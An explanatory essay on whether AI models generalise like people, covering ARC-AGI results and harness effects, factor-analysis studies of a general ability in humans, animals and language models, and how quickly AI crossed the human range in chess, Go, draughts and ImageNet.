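AI companies now also pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write tasks with marking schemes, and buy practice environments for training models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in December 2025 that this spending counts against the idea that human-level AI is close. He reasoned that people don't need to practise with every piece of software before they start a job, and that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, nobody would need to train them in these skills beforehand.

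Patel's example was a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel agreed that someone could train a classifier for it, but replied that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job is full of such small tasks. A human assistant learns each one from a little feedback, and building a training set for every one would rarely be worthwhile. This is a new form of the complaint about labelled data, because models that are now useful without labels still need specially prepared training material to become reliable at a particular job.

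A month earlier Ilya Sutskever, one of the three builders of the 2012 ImageNet network and later a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to an extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have a better career. As one possible reason, Sutskever suggested that companies choose training environments with published tests in mind, so models improve faster on the tests than in actual use.

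One reply is that poor generalisation won't matter much. Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that companies could automate office work job by job even if algorithms stopped improving, because the work is valuable enough and data on it is easy enough to collect. They answer a forecast about the economy but concede the critics' point about intelligence, because they describe a system that needs separate preparation for each job.

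Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a different answer on the same podcast in February 2026. He recalled that early language models, trained on a narrow range of text, generalised poorly, and that models began to generalise only when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expected reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it spread from mathematics and code to many other tasks. In his view, the training environments do not have to cover every skill, just as the training text does not have to contain every sentence. Amodei granted that models need far more data than a person does, but he placed their training somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution of the human brain.

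Sutskever thought evolution explained only part of the difference. It may have prepared people to see and to walk, but their distant ancestors did not write software, and people still learn to program from comparatively few examples. That is a good reason to doubt that inherited knowledge accounts for all of the human advantage, but it does not rule out an inherited method of learning, which long training might also give to a model.

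Commercial results are hard to interpret on this point. The car-repair software company Partly (2026) claims that its specialised model, built using parts hand-labelled by former estimators, identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars, compared with 4 in 20 for the best general model. The gap was much smaller for finding the exact replacement part, at 75 per cent to 63 per cent. These are the vendor's own figures. Its model also draws on licensed manufacturers' data, while the general models had the open web, and a clever person without the manufacturers' data would struggle too. The comparison shows that prepared data still has commercial value, but not whether the general models failed to generalise or lacked the necessary information.

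### Tests of unfamiliar tasks

Testing generalisation requires tasks that nobody could have prepared a model for. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, designed his ARC puzzles for that purpose, and the nonprofit ARC Prize now maintains them under the name ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task has its own rule and consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, a 2026 post by Cognizant, explains that two to six pairs of grids demonstrate the rule, such as "remove everything except the largest shape" or "let the objects fall as if under gravity". The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid to produce the output.

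People do well on these puzzles, though not perfectly. In studies of the general public, the average person solved about 64 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 60 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The human score of 100 per cent often listed beside the machines' scores on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task.

ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and for five years language models solved almost none of its tasks. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice tasks.

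ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder rules, and scores fell sharply. That June, ARC Prize reported "common and complete failure" by the reasoning models of every major laboratory and said that AGI still needed new ideas. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of 1,455 teams in that year's public competition reached 24 per cent, at 20 cents per task. The best commercial model had scored 37.6 per cent when ARC Prize reviewed the year in December.

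The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) treated broad knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems as "orthogonal challenges". Its evidence was that large language models scored above 90 per cent in many subjects of a standard knowledge test but below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Four months later, Anthropic's model scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). If the two abilities were ever independent in language models, the wide gap between the scores did not last long.

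The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, then apply those lessons to harder levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can be overfitted once developers produce training data aimed at them. Ten people tried each game and at least two had to solve it, according to a copy of the launch report on the website Elektrine.

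ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player uses. At launch, ARC Prize divided the human number of actions on a level by the machine's number, squared the result and capped it at 1. A machine that needed twice as many actions as people got 25 per cent for the level, and one that needed ten times as many got 1 per cent. A very low score can therefore mean that a model used too many actions to find solutions or that it found none. Models did fail badly at first. Two leading models of the spring, examined in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

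### Two scores for one model

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model keeps only the notes it has written from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them.

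OpenAI had raised the issue in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted the method. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as companies report them and the cost.

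Which score to use depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the older model had used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase for two months. For a comparison with people, Astra's 99.9 per cent is arguably fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

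Astra was also efficient. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had tested roughly 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The median for each level includes only people who finished it, so those who gave up do not make Astra look better. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. Whatever is true of their training, the best models can now learn a new puzzle game from less experience than most people need.

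Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

| Model | Month (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1 | 5.81 |
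| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The figures appear to be each model's best result, so those from September onwards belong beside Astra's 99.9 per cent rather than its 62.7.

### General learning or training for the test

These gains could come from models getting better at learning in general or from developers training them for the test. Developers can't train on the hidden games, but ARC Prize publishes sample games, and anyone can invent thousands more in the same style.

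Tiny models can score well on ARC puzzles if they are trained specifically for them. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters on nothing but ARC puzzles and variations on them, for about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, matching o3's first result, though on a different set of tasks. Vakde trained a model from scratch that scored 44 per cent, and observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks. Neither network can do anything else, such as hold a conversation. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore does not show that a system is general, and Chollet was too optimistic when he originally hoped that the puzzles would be hard to prepare for.

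The same two networks are also evidence for the other side, because their skill barely carries over to ARC-AGI-2. They score about 17 and 7 per cent on it, while leading models score above 90. Preparation this simple can't explain the leading models' results on ARC-AGI-2, though much larger and better-designed preparation might.

The table contains stronger evidence that ability on one version doesn't guarantee ability on the next. GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on the grids but under 8 on the games. Inkling 2 Small is 20 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the grids but behind it on the games. Differences in harness may explain some of this. By OpenAI's own account, though, its two settings triple the score, and tripling 2.55 or 7.78 still leaves it far below 90.

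AI systems have also beaten each new version faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. General learning would produce this pattern, but so would companies starting work on a prestigious new test as soon as they notice it. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories, though it says that sponsors get no special access to its hidden tests and no influence over when it publishes results. Leaked answers are in any case unlikely to explain how a model outpaces most people at a game it has to explore.

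The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. A model that practises on thousands of invented games and then masters a hidden one has generalised, though how far the skill extends remains uncertain. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute Astra's records to heavy optimisation of prompts rather than general intelligence. That explanation fits poorly with features that only preserve the model's own reasoning, and it doesn't account for the 62.7 per cent that Astra scored without them. ARC Prize gives a better reason for caution in declining to call Astra an AGI, which is that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while most work outside them has neither.

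The skill seems to have limits even among simple tasks. In the autumn of 2026 Google introduced a test of 544 elementary questions, such as what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months, but invites the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he continued to use a rival model for most of his work. This is one user's opinion, but the model family he was judging has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

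The most informative result would be a model's score on a new kind of test that its developers had no chance to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 provided such a result in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Models have since mastered it, but they have not faced an equally unfamiliar successor. ARC Prize says it is still working out what the next generation of tests should cover, and mentions open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

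## Whether different abilities rise together

GPT-5.6 did very well on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If gaps like this are common, a single score for ability is misleading, because two systems with the same score may be good at quite different things. If instead a system that leads on one test nearly always leads on the others, a single score loses little information, and the weight given to each test hardly matters.

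Researchers measure how closely two abilities are related by their correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose two subjects are picked at random from a large group whose scores follow a bell curve. If two tests correlate at 0.82, the subject who scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 81 times in 100. At a correlation of 0.3, this happens about 60 times in 100, only a little more than the 50 expected by chance.

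### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising many correlations at once. Researchers give k tests to a group and rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, or spread, of 1. The total variance is then k. Next they look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from subject to subject, called the first principal component. Its share of the total variance tells them how much of the difference between subjects one number can capture. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the share is:

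(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

For five tests that correlate at 0.82, this gives 86 per cent. For ten tests at 0.3, it gives 37 per cent.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends partly on the number of tests. Even with five completely unrelated tests, the share is 20 per cent, because a component identical to any one test would explain that much. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the share is 44 per cent with five tests but 37 per cent with ten. A short list of tests therefore makes a general ability look stronger than a long list does, so comparing the correlations themselves is safer.

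Strictly speaking, a factor differs from a component because a factor model counts only the variance that tests share and leaves out what is specific to each test, including measurement error. A test's loading on a factor shows how strongly the test is related to that factor.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis, a stricter method, keeps only the components that are larger than those from randomly shuffled data. Researchers then rotate the factors, which is like choosing the axes for a map. One can describe the same town's position by north and east, or by distance along a river and distance from its bank. Similarly, rotation can turn one broad factor and some minor ones into several factors of similar size without changing how well they fit the data.

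### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in different subjects. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even classics and music correlated at 0.63. He proposed that one quantity, general intelligence or g, explained all the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. With ten tests, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56.

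The finding that different abilities rise together is among the most reliable in psychology. It recurs across populations and cultures, and general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The general factor also predicts school attainment, job performance and health, which is why many psychologists resist Gardner's division of intelligence into separate kinds. But it accounts for only 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people on these tests, so a single number leaves out roughly half. An employer looking for spatial ability would learn something from a general score but more from a spatial test.

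These correlations do not prove that g is a real capacity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations can arise because tests draw on overlapping sets of small, independent mental elements. If there are 100 such elements and each test uses 50 of them picked at random, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though none of the elements is a general ability.

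Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. In their model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what she reads, and reading teaches her more words. When growth stops, each ability has reached this level:

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij × x_j, summed over all the other abilities j

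Here x_i is the final level of ability i, K_i is the limit it would have reached alone, and M_ij is how strongly ability j raises it. Suppose there are ten abilities, every M is 0.06, and each person's ten limits are unrelated. The final levels then correlate at about 0.30, and the first component accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance. A psychologist who saw only the test scores would find a general factor, although nothing in the model corresponds to g.

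Mutualism and a common cause can produce the same table of correlations when people are tested only once. Testing them repeatedly helps distinguish the two explanations. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice and reported in 2017 that those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. This supports the idea that abilities help each other grow, though a common cause might also contribute.

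If g comes from the way abilities develop together in a child, a machine that acquires them differently may lack it.

### General ability in animals

Macphail treated the ranking of species as a matter for experiment, and researchers have since looked for a general factor both within species and across them. Either could exist without the other. For example, mice might outperform goldfish on every task even if the mice that do well on one task do no better than other mice on the rest.

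In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including mazes, odours and the avoidance of unpleasant stimuli. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. That factor would account for 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated, so the implied correlation between tasks is only about 0.23. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from studies of many species and found an average of 0.185. At that level, the better of two animals on one task is also the better on another about 56 times in 100. The correlations may be weak partly because of the tests, since an animal that is frightened or not hungry performs badly, which lowers the correlations even if a general ability exists.

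The evidence for general differences between species is stronger, at least among primates. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected published reports on 62 primate species. They counted examples of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food, and corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. The five measures rose together, and a single component accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. Earlier, Robert Deaner and colleagues had combined laboratory results on 24 groups of closely related primates and found that some groups did better than others across many kinds of task, and that the great apes did best.

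These results count against Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect. They support a rough ranking within one branch of the evolutionary tree, whose members have similar hands, eyes and ways of life. They do not show where an octopus or a honeybee would rank.

In the comparison most relevant to people and machines, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half in 2007. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children did far better on social problems, such as learning from a demonstration. In 2010 the team analysed differences between individuals and found that a single general factor did not fit the results for either the children or the chimpanzees.

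### The first studies of language models

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each language model as a subject and each benchmark as a test. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the models' capabilities were not a single ability. But 27 tasks produce 351 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate well from 29 models.

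David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024, with 591 models and 12 benchmarks grouped into four broad abilities. Every correlation was positive, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. But they preferred the term "general achievement" to "intelligence", because the benchmarks mostly tested what models had learned and gave little evidence that they could solve new kinds of problem.

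The models in both studies are now far out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. On benchmarks of this kind, the general factor in language models is clearly stronger than the one in people.

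### Models of different sizes and dates

Differences in model size and release date could produce such a factor on their own. Researchers who test people usually compare those of about the same age, but a sample of language models may range from small, early systems to large, recent ones. In a sample like that, nearly any two abilities will correlate.

Krakauer tested the effect of release date. He gathered published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), coding (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

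He then estimated the trend in scores on each benchmark over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The correlations stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Release date therefore explains a modest part of the general factor. This correction doesn't remove the effect of model size, since large and small models can come out in the same month.

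The rise in Krakauer's title refers partly to the improvement in the models, whose scores on the general component climbed with release date, and partly to the component's share of the variance. That share reached 92 per cent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. It was 64 per cent among four later models tested on a shorter list of benchmarks, but four models are too few for any statistical test. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies developing their models in different ways, as some trained them to reason at length and others specialised them for coding or gave them tools.

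That is plausible, but the fall in correlations has another possible cause. By 2024 the better models had begun to cluster near the top of the easier benchmarks. When most scores are between 90 and 95 per cent, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, and correlations drop even if the models' abilities have not diverged. Seven models in each period are too few to show which explanation is right.

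One of Krakauer's figures also conflicts with the others. He reports an average correlation of 0.82 among the five benchmarks and a first component that explains 90 per cent of the variance. An average of 0.82 implies about 86 per cent, and 90 per cent would need an average of about 0.875. The 0.82 also appears as the average for a different list of eight benchmarks, which may explain the mismatch. His figures agree after the correction for date, since an average of 0.71 gives 77 per cent.

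Krakauer goes further and infers that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, because seven of the ten correlations left after he subtracts the general component are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Because the five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, removing it amounts to comparing each model's scores with that model's own average, and no model can beat its own average on everything. With five tests, this alone brings the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, very close to the −0.24 he found.

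The pattern among those correlations is more informative than their average. Models that did better than expected on competition mathematics also tended to do so on hard science questions, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.53 between school arithmetic and coding, but −0.80 between school arithmetic and hard science. Models of similar overall strength seem to lean towards either difficult reasoning or routine execution.

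In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the effect of model size across 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after Kearns removed what a model's number of parameters would predict. For 19 tests, the formula turns these averages into shares of about 66 and 51 per cent, so size accounts for some of the common variation but leaves much of it unexplained.

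Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, that factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then built a model in which size influences ability and each score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. In this model, three large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

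The thesis's own comparisons undercut this argument. A version that kept the S-shaped curve but left out model size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so it was the curve that broke up the factor, not the information about size. All three factors also rise with model size, so a model strong in one tends to be strong in the others. Kearns's method did predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis with less average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

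A factor that only tracked model size would still be real, because if larger models are better at nearly everything, abilities do rise together. That is enough for someone who uses a single number to describe AI progress from one generation to the next. A buyer choosing between two models of similar size or age needs to know how strongly abilities correlate after accounting for size or age. At Krakauer's correlation of 0.71, the model that leads on one test also leads on another about 75% of the time, compared with about 66% at Kearns's 0.48.

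### One factor or several

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding of a single factor. The researchers tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors by Kaiser's rule and by requiring that the factors together explain 85 per cent of the variance, while Haznitrama and colleagues used the stricter parallel analysis. Maimon and colleagues also required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so a general tendency could only appear spread across several of them. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

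The choice of tasks also matters, because a wider range leaves more room for models to have different strengths. The ten benchmarks in the 2026 study are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding for advanced models. The 44 tasks also include summarising news, reading contracts, spotting social bias and judging offensive comments.

The eight factors reflect more than noise. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30 per cent of the models at random, the factors changed direction by less than 14 degrees. Two models with almost equal ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, also had clearly different profiles on the eight skills. But the average of the eight skills predicted people's overall preferences less well than the plain average of the task scores. Their correlations with the Arena order of 13 models were about 0.73 and 0.86, respectively.

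*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures by fitting each to the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. The table gives each structure's error in reproducing the correlations between questions, where lower is better, and its accuracy in predicting answers not used in the fitting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

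| Structure | Error on correlations | Accuracy on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Separate benchmark factors that correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
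| A general factor plus benchmark factors that correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, a bifactor model. The sixth reproduces the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests that it fits chance patterns in the data. A model with only separate factors predicts answers well but doesn't explain why results on different benchmarks are correlated. The third structure is nearly as good as the fifth, and both contain a general factor and more specific ones.

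But the specific factors are hard to interpret. When Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. A factor named after a reasoning benchmark may therefore reflect the format of the benchmark's questions as much as any ability to reason.

In this sample, making a model larger raised its general ability, while tuning it for a purpose mostly changed its profile of strengths and weaknesses. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the general factor rose by about 1.05 units on its scale. The factor specific to a test of broad knowledge rose by about half a unit, and the other specific factors barely changed. Training a model to follow instructions raised the instruction-following factor by 1.82 units and seemed to lower the factor for reasoning about stories, though that effect varied a good deal between analyses.

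Samples of this kind are less informative than their size suggests. Many entries on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so they aren't independent subjects. Closely related species cause the same problem in animal studies. After a correction for who had submitted each model and how it was trained, only one model from the top 1 per cent of the leaderboard stayed there, though about 90 per cent remained in the top tenth. The general factor reliably separates strong models from weak ones, but it gives little support to claims about which of the best models is ahead.

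### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is meant to solve a practical problem. No model has taken every benchmark, and older benchmarks become useless for comparison once all new models get nearly full marks. Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that:

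expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it about 88 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores come closest to the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

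The slopes that weight the benchmarks come from the data, but the choice of benchmarks also affects the weighting, because ten coding tests will pull the index towards coding. The spacing of the scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows this particular curve. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't reveal a second. To look for one, Greg Burnham of Epoch ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores in 2025. The first component was general capability. The second component distinguished models that did well at long tasks with software tools but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, so he called it "Claudiness". This dimension probably reflects Anthropic's priorities more than the structure of intelligence,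 and it could change if those priorities change. But it shows that two models with the same index score can have different strengths.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all its subjects share. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories in their percentage score for AGI. When every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything, and the test drops out of the analysis. The general factor can then account for nearly all the differences between models even if all of them lack an ability that people have.

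Selection also makes scores rise together, because most benchmarks set text questions with answers that are easy to mark, and companies work on the same well-known benchmarks at the same time. Correlations can be much weaker outside this familiar set. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between coding and a harder test of general knowledge, though from few models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture versions of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the subject finds the missing piece of a pattern. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Both figures are very uncertain because the samples are so small, but they are a reason not to assume that the general factor extends to every new test.

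### What a joint test of people and machines would need

Finding one general factor in people and another in language models would not be enough to place both groups on a single scale.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 50 | 55 |
| Person 3 | 60 | 65 |
| Model 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 40 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the people and among the models, so one number can rank the members of each group without any loss. But every model scores above every person on test 1 and below every person on test 2. Across all six people and models, the correlation is −0.47. How the two groups compare overall depends entirely on how the tests are weighted, however strong the general factor is within each group.

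A joint test would therefore have to give people and models the same tasks under comparable conditions. The examiners would have to decide what help to allow, since a model with access to its whole conversation doesn't have to remember earlier moves, while a person without paper does. They would also need tasks that neither group had practised, chosen without regard to which group does well on them.

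The most important check is whether a person and a model with the same general score are about equally likely to succeed at each task. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance and test for it when they compare people from different countries or age groups. Where it fails, as in the table, the same score reflects different abilities in the two groups.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small, preliminary comparison of ten models and up to 11 people. In one test, the subject searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People scored 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the examiners added a description in words. The people mostly had trouble remembering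 where they had looked, while the models had trouble using information they had been given.

The order of difficulty also differed between models and people. On Raven's matrices, nine people solved only about 44 per cent of problems written in symbols, while people in an earlier study averaged 81 per cent on the picture version. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. Across tests and formats, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had an order of difficulty that matched people's as closely as people's match each other. For the other eight models, the agreement was near zero or negative.

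Eleven volunteers are far too few to establish a common scale, and the models in the study date from 2025. But the two models that came closest to the human order of difficulty were among the strongest of the ten. If later models match that order more closely, it would be easier to justify comparing them with people by a single score on these tasks, though each new kind of task would need the same check.

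## How fast and how evenly AI crosses the human range

Even a test that put people and models on one scale would not settle how much of that scale the human range covers. Yudkowsky drew the range as very short in his diagram, and expected AI to cross it in about a month after taking much longer to pass mice and chimpanzees. One way to check this is to look at how quickly AI crossed the human range on tasks it has already mastered.

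### Crossing times in four tasks

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, worked out when programs first attempted several tasks, when they reached the level of a beginner, and when they matched or overtook the best humans.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level to best human level | Further progress, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
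| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | 3 years |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, until perfect play |
| ImageNet photographs | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | 5 years |

Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them. Beginners are rated around 800, average players 1500 and professionals 2200, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program played at about 800 according to a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player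 overall.

The evidence for the other two games is thinner. Early Go programs had no ratings because they did not play in human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that they were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In draughts, Arthur Samuel's program, which reportedly beat novices easily, appeared on television in 1956. In 1994 Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), warns that its data for this game are somewhat unreliable. But even if any one of these dates were wrong by ten years, the crossing in each game would still have taken decades.

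The results for classifying photographs fit Yudkowsky's view better, since programs took a long time to reach the human range and then crossed it quickly. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its human levels on very few people. Five volunteers each named between 74 and 89 per cent of the pictures correctly, with a median of 81, and one annotator who had studied the categories got 94.9 per cent. Programs reached 84.7 per cent in 2012 and 95.5 per cent in 2015. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand classes, so the best human performance could be well above that annotator's.

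One can object that these histories stretch the human range by including people who have barely learned the task. A beginner's chess rating of 800 mostly reflects lack of practice, whereas Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in intelligence. If only trained players count, the range in chess runs from 2200 to 2882, a third of the full range. The program Belle reached a master's rating in 1983, so crossing this narrower range took about 23 years. In Go, leaving out beginners shortens the crossing much more. No program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and twenty months later AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Counting only trained players therefore shortens the crossing a great deal, but not to a month.

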